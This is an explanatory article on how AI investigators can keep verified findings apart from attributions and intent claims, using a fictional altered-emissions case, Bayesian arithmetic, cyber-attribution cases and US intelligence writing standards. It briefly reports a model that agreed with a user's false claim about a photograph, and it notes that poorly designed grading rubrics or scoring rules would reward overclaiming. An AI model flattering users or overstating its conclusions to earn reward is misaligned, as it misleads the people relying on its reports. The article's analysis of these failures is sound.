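# Training AI investigators to separate verified findings from claims of attribution and intent

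## What counts as a finding, an attribution and a claim of intent

An AI investigator is a language model that gathers evidence with software tools and writes a report on what happened. Some read a computer network's logs after a break-in. Others do open-source investigation (OSINT), which uses only material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, photographs and public registries.

AI investigators' reports contain three kinds of statement. A finding is a statement about what happened that another person can check against the preserved evidence. An attribution is about who is responsible, and an intent claim is about what the responsible party knew, wanted or meant. An attribution or an intent claim becomes an accusation when readers will take it to mean that an identifiable party did wrong. All three kinds are written in the same past tense ("the entries changed", "the company changed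 them", "the company covered its tracks"), so readers can't tell from the grammar where the evidence stops supporting the claims.

### An altered database

Suppose a regional government keeps a public database of factory emissions, and registered users can correct the entries. On the night of 3 March, 41 entries change. The monitoring stations still hold their original readings, which match the old figures, so the new figures are wrong. The database's log records the IP address behind the requests. The address belongs to a cloud company, whose records list Norvane, a fictional cement maker, as the customer renting the server at that address on 3 March. All 41 entries concern Norvane's plants. Every new figure is lower than the one it replaced, and the changes spare Norvane a fine.

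An investigator could write any of these sentences:

- Finding: "On 3 March, requests from a server that Norvane was renting changed 41 entries for Norvane's plants, and every new figure is lower than the station's reading."
- Attribution: "Norvane changed the entries."
- Intent claim: "Norvane changed the entries to escape a fine."

The finding needs the log, copies of the database from before and after, the station readings and a dated rental record, and anyone who has these can check it. Even at this level it is easy to claim slightly more than the evidence supports. *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, a Reuters Institute article by staff of the human-rights group WITNESS, describes a video that Iranian state media circulated as a recording of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish. Nobody disputes the strike. Fact-checkers matched the buildings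 and declared the video genuine, while specialists in AI detection pointed to odd blurring and to a blast that moved people and motorcycles unnaturally. "The strike happened" and "this footage shows it" are separate findings, and good evidence for one does little to support the other. The same problem arises in Norvane's case if someone could have edited the log.

Linking the server to Norvane takes a different kind of evidence. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin separates three answers to "who is responsible?": a machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In his scenario, an attack on a computer at a US Defense Department facility comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is 84. George, who is in Greece, has taken over her computer, so an investigator who stopped at its address would accuse the wrong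 person. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the head of that group is friends with a Russian intelligence officer who has complained about the facility.

The rental record in Norvane's case identifies a machine. An employee under orders, a contractor with private motives and an intruder would all leave the same line in the log. To name a person, an investigator would need to know who held the log-in keys that night, which of them had a session open, and whether anyone had stolen a key. To name the company, the investigator would also need evidence that this person worked for Norvane and acted on its instructions or with its knowledge.

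The intent claim needs evidence of what people at Norvane knew and meant to do. Norvane might upload its readings with a script that has begun to convert units wrongly, which would lower the figures and remove the fine without anyone intending it. An investigator could distinguish this from deliberate falsification by checking the script's change history, messages among the staff, whether the same error lowered figures in months when no fine was at stake, and what Norvane did once someone pointed the error out. Norvane benefits in either case, so the benefit is weaker evidence of motive than it seems, and probability theory can quantify how weak. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) makes the general point that forensic traces can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to form and test hypotheses about motive, and uncertainty tends to grow as they do.

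Lin points out that investigators can sometimes infer bad intent before they know who acted, because some behavior is very unlikely to be accidental. If whoever changed the 41 entries also tried to erase the log, that person wanted to avoid notice. But a claim about *Norvane's* intent still depends on the attribution to Norvane, so it is subject to every doubt about that attribution, as well as new ones.

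In January 2012, two leading figures in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, and a system administrator published a blog post about vandalism of the map. According to The Register's *Google accused of vandalising OpenStreetMap* (2012), the post reported that users at Google's network addresses in India were deleting and moving map data and reversing one-way streets. It linked the edits to an incident the previous week, in which Mocality, a Kenyan business directory, had caught people at Google misusing its listings. Tom Hughes, the administrator who had first noticed the edits, called the post "grossly irresponsible and wholly inappropriate". He said that there were two accounts, possibly belonging to one person, presumably working for Google, and that nothing distinguished the edits from the bogus ones the project dealt with all the time. Google then said that the two people were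 contractors on its network "acting on their own behalf" (UPI, 2012), but there is only Google's word for this. The attribution to Google's network held up, but the case against the company rested mostly on what had happened to Mocality.

Among people who build language models, "attribution" usually means linking generated text to the source that supports it. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text with traceable evidence and found that 62% used the term for this kind of work. A report can link its claims to the right sources and still name the wrong culprit. For example, "Norvane changed the entries" might link to the right log file even though that file identifies only a server. From here on, "attribution" means naming the responsible party, and "citing" means linking text to its supporting source.

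### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is how probable the writer thinks a statement is. Analytic confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are. They often rise together, which is why people confuse them, but they can come apart. Take two sentences about the same night:

- "Someone working for Norvane very probably sent the requests; the evidence is the rental record and the general rarity of hijacked servers."
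- "The cloud company's own staff very probably had no part in it, with perhaps a 3% chance that they did; an outside auditor checked the complete access logs and found no staff session on that server."

The likelihood given for Norvane's people is high but based on thin evidence, so one report of a stolen key could overturn that judgment. The 3% likelihood for the cloud company's staff is based on good evidence, and few plausible discoveries would change it.

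In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use playing cards to show that solid reasoning can support any probability. A card from a shuffled deck has a one-in-two chance of being black and a one-in-thirteen chance of being an ace, and both estimates are equally well founded. But an analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how much the judgment relies on evidence from the case rather than prior assumptions, how wide a range of estimates reasonable people could defend, and how much new information might change the answer.

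The case of al-Kibar, a site in Syria, shows why an intelligence judgment needs a statement of confidence as well as a probability. According to reports in 2007, the Syrian government was building a nuclear reactor there. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls telling President George W. Bush that the site was of course part of a weapons program, but that he could offer this judgment only "with low confidence" because analysts could find none of the program's other parts. Bush decided against a strike. A probability alone would have hidden the low confidence that settled his decision. By contrast, Michael Morell, a former head of analysis at the CIA, thought that analysts' worst error over Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion was never rigorously asking how confident they were. He considered this worse than reaching the wrong conclusion.

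Readers, too, confuse likelihood with confidence. Assessments that gave both in one sentence puzzled senior officials, according to the National Intelligence University. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence analysts, forbids combining them in a sentence.

### Overclaiming and over-hedging

Overclaiming is stating a conclusion more strongly than the evidence allows. A writer can do it without stating a false fact, often through the choice of verb alone. "Norvane hid its emissions" implies that Norvane acted, knew the true figures and wanted nobody else to see them. "The edits targeted Norvane's plants" implies that someone picked those plants on purpose. The log contains none of this. Wikipedia's editors put a lot of effort into removing such words, and Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky studied their edits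 in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*. One class of bias they found is framing bias, which comes from using words that praise or that reflect one side's point of view.

Headlines can also overstate a finding. The OpenStreetMap post, as reporters quoted it, concerned users at Google's addresses. *Google fingered in another hack attack* (Mawson, 2012) calls this a hack in its headline, and its opening sentence reports OpenStreetMap as claiming that Google itself had been altering the maps. Further down, the article gives Google's statement about the contractors and Hughes's objections at some length. Careful text below a misleading headline does not fully correct the impression it leaves. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014), students read stories under headlines that either fitted the text or stressed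 a side issue. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, those who had read the misleading headline averaged 46% on a quiz about the story, against 58% for the others. An AI investigator's equivalent of a headline is the summary at the top of its report, which may be the only part that a busy client reads.

A writer can also imply intent by how they arrange statements. Suppose a report says, "On 1 March the regulator announced a review of Norvane's permits. On 3 March a server rented by Norvane changed 41 entries. On 5 March Norvane's share price rose." Each sentence could be true, but together they amount to an accusation of fraud. The accusation would look much weaker if the writer added that Norvane corrects entries from that server every month at the regulator's request.

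American courts disagree about whether true statements can be libelous because of what they imply. *The Problem of Indirect Defamation* (Cohn, 1993) describes a Tennessee case, *Memphis Publishing Co. v Nichols*. A newspaper reported that a woman had arrived at the home of Ruth Ann Nichols, found her husband there with Nichols, and shot Nichols. Every reported fact was true, but the article left out that several other people were in the house, and Nichols sued over the implied affair. The state's supreme court refused to throw the case out. Its test was whether the published version would have a different effect on a reader's mind than the full truth would have had. A Massachusetts court, by contrast, found no libel in a newsletter's riddle that pointed to an elected official through five true clues, since a public official could not recover over statements that were true as far as they went.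 Whichever rule is right for libel, the Tennessee test is a good one for a report because a writer can apply it before publishing, by adding the omitted fact and checking whether the story changes.

Rephrasing an accusation as a question does little to avoid making it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that people who overhear a leading question assume the questioner had some reason to ask it, and treat the question as evidence. "Did Norvane cook its books?" therefore has some of the same effect as "Norvane cooked its books". Kapferer, drawing on studies of rumor and denial, reports that innuendo persuades less than a direct charge but still leaves a bad impression, even when the source has little credibility.

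A writer who follows this advice can still err by being too vague. The sentence "It is possible that certain entries may have been affected by activity potentially associated with third-party infrastructure" contains no accusation, but it omits the 41 entries, the date, the server and the rental record, all of which the evidence establishes. Norvane's regulator could not act on it, and Norvane could not rebut it. ODNI says analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce their risk of being wrong. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote US intelligence estimates, recommends deciding how likely something is before choosing words that convey that exact judgment.

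A hedge belongs on the statement that is in doubt. A fair report on Norvane might read as follows, with no hedge on the first sentence because it is not in doubt: "Requests from a server that Norvane was renting changed 41 entries on 3 March, each in Norvane's favor. The records do not show who sent the requests. Someone working for Norvane most likely sent them, but we have not ruled out a stolen key. A fault in an upload script would produce the same changes as a deliberate edit, and we have seen no evidence that distinguishes the two. Norvane's access records and the script's history probably would."

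### How an AI investigator works

A language model by itself only produces text. To investigate, it runs inside a loop. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes this loop. The model plans a step and writes a request to a tool, which is an ordinary program such as a web search, a database query or a service that looks up who owns a network address. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model plans another step. In Norvane's case, it might pull the log, look up the address, search for the customer behind it, and compare the entries with the station readings. When the model has enough information or has used up its budget, it writes the report.

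In larger systems, a lead model gives parts of the job to other agents, which run on the same model or different ones, and each sends back a short summary. "A server that Norvane was renting" can become "Norvane's server" in one summary and "Norvane" in the next, and a lead model that never opens the log cannot catch the change. Palmieri and colleagues found plenty of research on collecting and analyzing material but much less on verifying and reporting it. Of the 48 papers they coded in detail, only one measured how often an open-source investigation system made things up over a whole investigation. It reported a rate of 4%, under favorable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce.

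Calibration is how closely an investigator's stated probabilities match how often its statements prove true. When a well-calibrated investigator marks statements as 80% likely, about eight in ten of them are true. Measuring calibration takes many statements, so a single report is not enough.

An AI investigator abstains when it says that the evidence does not settle a question instead of answering it. WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, describe asking an earlier version of Google's Gemini to trace a fake video of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shoplifting. Gemini found no match but offered irrelevant information instead of abstaining. It also correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked neutrally, then agreed that the photograph showed fires in Los Angeles when they said they had read that it did. A client who asks an AI investigator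 to confirm that Norvane did it puts the same kind of pressure on the investigator.

A grader model is a language model that scores another model's output against a rubric, a written list of what earns or loses points. Developers use graders because people cannot read millions of reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader or some other check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the rubric gives points for naming a culprit but none for correctly reporting that the records do not identify one, training will produce a model that names culprits.

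## The probability case for separating the three

The finding, the attribution and the intent claim about Norvane differ in probability, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. These probabilities are only illustrations, and a real investigator would have to defend each one, but they would combine in the same way whatever their values.

### From the server to the company

Suppose that before tracing the requests, an investigator assigns a 0.2 probability that someone acting for Norvane made the changes. The remaining 0.8 covers rivals, activists, pranksters and everyone else who could edit the database. The investigator then learns that the requests came from Norvane's rented server. If someone acting for Norvane made the changes, the probability of this evidence is 0.8 rather than 1, because that person might have used a different machine. If someone else made them, it is 0.1, because that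 person would have needed a way into the server.

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. Imagine 100 cases like this one. Norvane is responsible in 20 of them, and its server turns up in 16 of those 20. Someone else is responsible in the other 80, and Norvane's server turns up in 8 of those. So the server turns up in 24 cases, and Norvane is responsible in 16 of the 24, which is 0.67. In symbols, H is the hypothesis that Norvane did it, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given":

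P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

= (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.67

The 0.1 is the probability that an innocent company's server would turn up. Concluding from it that Norvane is 90% likely to be guilty, when the calculation gives 67%, is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5% of people unrelated to the crime would match by chance. If the defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises it to about 17%, not 95%.

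The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over another. Here it is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 4 that Norvane did it become 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, as before.

If the investigator then discovers that the key to Norvane's server had been circulating on a public forum, someone else could easily have used it. The probability of seeing this evidence if someone else did it might rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The likelihood ratio would fall to 2.7, and the probability that Norvane did it would fall to 0.40. These numbers would change even though the log, the 41 entries and the rental record had not, because the investigator would have learned how easily another person could have produced them.

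### Evidence that fits but barely favors

Evidence can fit a hypothesis perfectly and do little to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an abuse case in which a child has a habit of rocking, and only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse rock. Whether the rocking is evidence of abuse also depends on how many abused children rock. If that rate is also 3%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

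In Norvane's case, all 41 new figures are lower than the old ones, as one would expect if staff falsified them to escape a fine. But a script that converts units wrongly pushes every figure in the same direction, so it has roughly a one-in-two chance of lowering them all. The likelihood ratio for falsification over a faulty script is therefore about 2. Treating the entries as 41 separate coin flips would have put it in the trillions. Even 2 may be too high, because staff would quickly fix an error that raised the figures and brought fines, so the errors that remain tend to help the company. Suppose that, before looking at the direction of the changes, the investigator assumed Norvane made them and put the odds of falsification at 3 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises those odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6.

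The same mistake occurs when several sources repeat one original. Say three websites report that a Norvane employee boasted about the edits, and each report, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, their ratios multiply to 27 and raise the probability that Norvane did it from 0.67 to 0.98. If all three copied one anonymous post, they count as one report, and the probability rises only to 0.86. An AI investigator can collect dozens of such pages in a minute, so it has to trace them to their origins before counting them.

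Sally Clark's trial in England shows how ignoring dependence can produce a misleading probability. Her two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998, and a pediatrician testified that the chance of one such death from natural causes in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this figure to get 1 in 73 million for both deaths. That calculation is valid only if the deaths were independent, but genes or surroundings may put both children in a family at risk. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

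Evidence can also be strong on one question and uninformative on another. In a puzzle that legal scholars call Small Town Murder, a man accused of a killing had driven to the town beforehand, either to commit the murder or to visit his mother. The drive doesn't favor either explanation, but it does help to show that he was in town. Norvane's rental record similarly has a likelihood ratio of 8 on who made the changes and about 1 on whether they were deliberate. Forensic scientists ask separately who left a trace, what that person did, and whether it was a crime. A DNA match bears directly only on the first question.

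### Planted evidence

Someone who wants to mislead an investigator will choose the evidence that the investigator finds most convincing. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) gives the ease of planting false evidence as one reason attribution is hard, and proposes software that helps analysts reason from conflicting information.

The possibility that a clue was planted limits how high its likelihood ratio can be. If there is a 1-in-20 chance that some other attacker would forge a given clue, the probability of seeing that clue when the suspect is innocent is at least 0.05, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20. This holds even if the clue would arise by coincidence only once in a million cases.

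The malware Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained such a forgery. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden list, called the Rich header, of the tools used to build each program. Kaspersky, a security company, found that the header in the malware's file-wiping component exactly matched one from the Lazarus group, hackers whom the US government links to North Korea. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a 1990s version of the tools. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from the 2010 version, which showed that someone had copied the header. A forged Lazarus header is much more likely if someone other than Lazarus built the program, so the header, which had been the best clue pointing to Lazarus, became evidence against the group's involvement.

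Kaspersky's accounts differ on how close its researchers came to accusing the wrong group. *The Olympic False Flag* says the match led them to conclude, preliminarily, that Lazarus was responsible, but the company's technical post says it seemed "too good to be true" from the beginning. The researchers could prove the forgery and judged that the forgers wanted Lazarus blamed, but they said they could not fully understand the motive. More than two years later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced charges against Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and noted that the charges were "merely accusations".

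A clue's value therefore depends on how hard it is to copy. Rid and Buchanan point out that attackers can easily fake their working hours and the language settings of their computers. Shared code can be better evidence. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu shared important modules that were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably confident that the same people wrote both. *ARCANE* (2026), a proposed system for attributing cyberattacks, bases confidence on consistency across many campaigns rather than on isolated observations. This protects against coincidence better than it protects against an imitator who has studied the earlier campaigns.

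### Why the whole story is less likely than its parts

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as inference in layers. The technical layer concerns how the intruders got in and what their code did. On the operational layer, analysts combine this with other information to work out the attack's design and the attacker's profile. The strategic layer concerns who is responsible and why. Analysts can start on any layer, and can return to one after a discovery on another.

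Rid and Buchanan give the example of an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike, in which a researcher used registration data to connect an intruder's nickname, "cpyy", to a man named Chen Ping. He then used details in Chen's online photographs to identify a building in Shanghai that was the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing because it combines several kinds of source. But each step relies on the one before, and if "cpyy" were somebody else, the photographs would show nothing about the intrusion.

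For Norvane, say the finding has a probability of 0.95, since someone might have tampered with the log. Given the finding, the probability that Norvane made the changes is 0.67. Given both, the probability that it meant to escape a fine is 0.6. The probability of the whole story is the product:

0.95 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.38

The story as a whole has only a 0.38 probability of being true, even though each link is more likely true than not. In about 5 of 100 such cases the finding itself is wrong, in 32 someone else made the changes, and in 25 Norvane made them without meaning to cheat. If a report gives only the 0.38, readers can't tell which of these doubts is largest, and so which records to ask for next.

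Readers tend to find a claim more probable when it includes a motive, because the motive makes the story more vivid. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told students about Mr. P., a secretive businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. The students ranked possible conclusions of the investigation by probability. Half of them were given the option that Mr. P. had killed an employee, and 23% of them ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. The other half were given the option that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% of them ranked it above drug addiction. The version with a motive cannot be more probable, because it excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defense.

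This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and professionals make it too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group put the chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations at 0.47%. Some of the effect might come from how people understand the word "probable", but Tversky and Kahneman found similar errors when people bet money on rolls of a die without the word being used.

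Evidence of a motive is different from a guess about one. Learning that Norvane faced a fine can properly raise the probability that it made the changes, but adding "to escape the fine" to that claim only adds something else that could be wrong. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) describes a wave of attacks on large US banks. An Islamist group claimed responsibility, but researchers disagreed about whether to believe it, and Senator Joe Lieberman said that Iran had carried out the attacks in response to US sanctions. His statement is true only if Iran carried out the attacks and did so because of the sanctions.

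### What can reveal intent

Intent is usually the least certain of the three because very different states of mind can produce the same conduct. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a cyberattack that causes a small power cut. Investigators cannot tell from the power cut alone whether the attack was a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance.

An investigator therefore needs evidence that would be common under one explanation and rare under the others. Even if Norvane's own staff sent the requests, there are at least four explanations:

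| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Accident: a script began converting units wrongly | The same ratio between every old and new figure, including at plants that faced no fine |
| Negligence: staff knew of the fault and left it alone | Warnings or complaints from before 3 March that nobody acted on |
| Instruction: a consultant told an employee to enter "corrected" figures | A message with the order and an innocent-sounding reason |
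| Deliberate purpose: staff falsified the figures to escape a fine | Figures that stop just below the legal limit, or test edits beforehand |

Suppose the new figures do stop just below the limit. Perhaps half of all falsifiers would choose such figures, but only one faulty script in a hundred would produce them by chance. This likelihood ratio of 50 raises the probability that the figures were falsified, rather than changed by a faulty script, from 0.6 to nearly 0.99. The probability of the whole story rises only from 0.38 to a little over 0.6, because an intruder trying to frame Norvane might have picked the same figures, so this strong evidence of intent does not reduce the doubt about who the culprit was.

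Attackers sometimes leave evidence of this kind. The malware in Ouroboros, an operation exposed in 2014, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggest what its operators were looking for. The type of damage can also help, since spies usually avoid damage that would reveal them, while saboteurs try to cause damage.

### When to accuse

How probable must an accusation be before an investigator makes it? Let p be the probability that it is true, C_f the cost of a false accusation and C_m the cost of a missed one. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, and not accusing has an expected cost of p × C_m. Accusing is the better choice when

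(1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m

which rearranges to

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The threshold is 0.9 if a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed one, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for criminal judges and argues that it should rise with the severity of the punishment an innocent person would suffer. Critics object that such formulas count only errors, although correct decisions may also differ in value. Günther replies that retributive justice treats all correct verdicts as equally good. An investigator can answer the objection without accepting that view by measuring C_f as how much worse it is to accuse an innocent party than to leave it alone, and C_m as how much worse it is to leave a guilty party alone than to accuse it.

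With a threshold of 0.9, the investigator can state the finding about Norvane, which has a probability of 0.95. The attribution falls well short, at 0.64 once the doubt about the log is included, and the full story of a company dodging a fine is even less likely. Publishing the finding alone also reduces the harm of not naming the culprit, because a regulator who reads it can demand Norvane's access records. If that halves C_m, the threshold for accusing rises to about 0.95.

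Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematical models of cyberattacks can seem more precise than they are and conceal a lack of insight. This is a fair worry about any single figure, so an investigator should try a range of priors. With the original likelihood ratio of 8, a prior between 0.1 and 0.4 gives a probability between 0.47 and 0.84 that Norvane did it. A probability of over 0.9 requires a prior above 0.53, which means the investigator already thought Norvane was probably responsible before tracing the server. Stronger evidence makes the prior matter much less. In an American paternity case, only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would have matched the child's genes, so any prior above about 0.008 gives a probability over 0.9.

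A high probability is also not enough if an obvious piece of evidence is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fenton and Neil's probability model of the Sally Clark case, which puts the probability of her guilt at 0.70 given the main trial evidence. Adding one later discovery, that her first son had signs of disease, lowers that probability to below 0.005. Before accusing Norvane, an investigator should at least have asked for the access records and the history of the upload script.

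Some would say that investigators should report probabilities and leave the thresholds for action to readers, and there is a good case for this. A regulator deciding whether to request a log might reasonably act on a probability of 0.2, while a court would want much more, and neither needs the investigator's opinion on how bad a mistake would be. Rid and Buchanan likewise leave it to governments to decide when an attribution is good enough to act on. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, writes that the question of when states should publicly name attackers has become more important, partly because states have become better at identifying them.

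The objection is right for a confidential report to someone who has to make a decision, but it is much weaker for a published report. Publishing "There is a 64% chance that Norvane changed the entries" harms Norvane immediately, and people will repeat the name without the number. Readers have little reason to consider that harm when they choose their own thresholds. So an investigator who publishes has to apply a threshold to the accusation itself, even when it comes with a probability.

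### Scoring honest probabilities

Reporting probabilities is useful only if they are honest. A proper scoring rule is a way of marking them under which an investigator expects the best score by reporting what it actually believes. One such rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If the investigator reports probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the statement turns out true and q² when it turns out false. An investigator that really believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

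p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is 2(q − p). It is zero when q = p, and the second derivative is positive, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty. The expected penalty equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so exaggerating adds the square of the exaggeration to the penalty. An investigator that believes the probability is 0.67 and reports 0.67 expects a penalty of 0.22. If it reports 0.95 instead, it expects 0.30.

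Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between the report and the truth, without squaring, an investigator that assigned a claim a probability of 0.67 would expect a penalty of 0.44 for reporting 0.67 and only 0.33 for reporting certainty. Developers who used that rule as a training reward would teach the model to overclaim.

The Brier score doesn't reward an investigator for asking relevant questions or writing a readable report. A system could get a nearly perfect score by stating with 99.9% confidence that the log lists 41 changes, then that it lists more than 40, and so on, without ever asking who held the server's key. The score also penalizes an overestimate of Norvane's guilt no more than an equally large underestimate, even if the overestimate would do far more harm. And the score can't be calculated until someone knows whether the claim is true,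 but investigators may never find out what Norvane's staff intended.

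## What intelligence standards require of a written judgment

The truth behind many intelligence reports never comes out, so readers can assess the judgments in them only by how the writer supported and worded them. US agencies address this mainly through ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), which includes several rules for separating what analysts know from what they infer.

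### From a runway to the Iraq estimate

Sherman Kent opened his 1964 essay on words of estimative probability with an officer who makes three statements about an aerial photograph. The officer first says that there is a new airfield at a certain spot, with a runway 10,000 feet long. Kent called this a fact. The officer then says that it is almost certainly a military airfield, which is an estimate of something knowable that the officer does not know for sure. Finally, the officer says that the country that built it could easily turn it into a strategic staging base, and possibly will. This statement is partly about other people's plans, on which the officer has almost no evidence.

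Kent knew that words can convey such estimates badly. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75%, but many colleagues resisted it.

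His essay did not discuss analytic confidence, according to a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the experiment.

In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate on Iraq stated near the top that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". That sentence is worded as a finding, but elsewhere the estimate conceded that the agencies had little specific information about the chemical stockpile, and said that Saddam Hussein "probably" had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents. Much of the case for recent chemical activity came from satellite images of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Analysts took the trucks for decontamination vehicles and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. A presidential commission later pointed out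 that such trucks had other uses, and that activity seemed to rise partly because satellites were photographing the sites more often. The analysts had seen trucks, assumed that the trucks served chemical weapons, and judged from this and other reports that Iraq had the weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the sentence about Baghdad overstated both what analysts knew and what they had judged. That year Congress passed a law requiring regular reviews of analytic quality, which led to the directive (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). ODNI issued the first version in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. It has since made two sets of technical amendments, one in December 2022. The amendments gave more independence to the official who hears complaints about biased analysis and required yearly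 training in the standards, but did not change the standards. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list that runs into 2025, shows no successor, but it also omits the amendments, so it may be incomplete.

### The rules on sources, likelihood and inference

Analysts must identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality. That can include a source's age, access and motives, and the chance that someone is using it to deceive. The directive requires this description in words, whereas the Admiralty system grades each report with a letter and a number. In Norvane's case, an analyst describing the rental record well would explain that a cloud company's billing department knows who pays for a server but not who logs in to it. ExecutiveGov reported that a companion standard has covered how to cite public and commercial material, including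 AI-backed services, since December 2024.

For likelihood, ODNI gives analysts two sets of seven terms and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. The UK government's "probability yardstick" also has seven steps, but with gaps between them:

| US directive | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
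| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The two scales differ most just below 50%. If an analyst sees a 42% chance that a company cheated, the American scale calls that "unlikely" and the British scale calls it "a realistic possibility", which sounds worse for the company. An AI investigator that has read documents from both countries may use either phrase, so it should print the percentages next to the words.

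Verbal scales also make it harder to see how uncertainty compounds. On the earlier figures, the attribution to Norvane and the claim about its motive are each "likely" if the step before holds, but the probability that the whole story is true is 0.38, which is "unlikely". A reader who sees only the word "likely" twice can't work this out.

The sentence about Baghdad most clearly breaks the directive's third tradecraft standard, which says analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments are conclusions based on the information, analysis and assumptions together. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name discoveries that would change the judgment.

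This division concerns how an analyst arrived at a statement, whereas findings, attributions and intent claims differ in what they are about, so the two divisions group statements differently. For example, the claim that the disputed footage from Tajrish shows a real strike is about what happened, but an analyst can reach it only by judgment. If a Norvane employee told an investigator that the company had ordered the edits, the fact that the employee said so would be underlying information, but the claim that the company ordered them would be a judgment that depends on whether to believe the employee. An AI investigator needs both divisions because it could correctly class "Norvane changed the entries" as an attribution and still present it as something the log shows.

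Analysts must also assess plausible alternative hypotheses, including their likelihood and the assumptions behind them. Noting at the end that other explanations remain possible would not be enough. For the Iraqi trucks, analysts would have had to ask what else tankers do at an ammunition depot and how that would look in the images.

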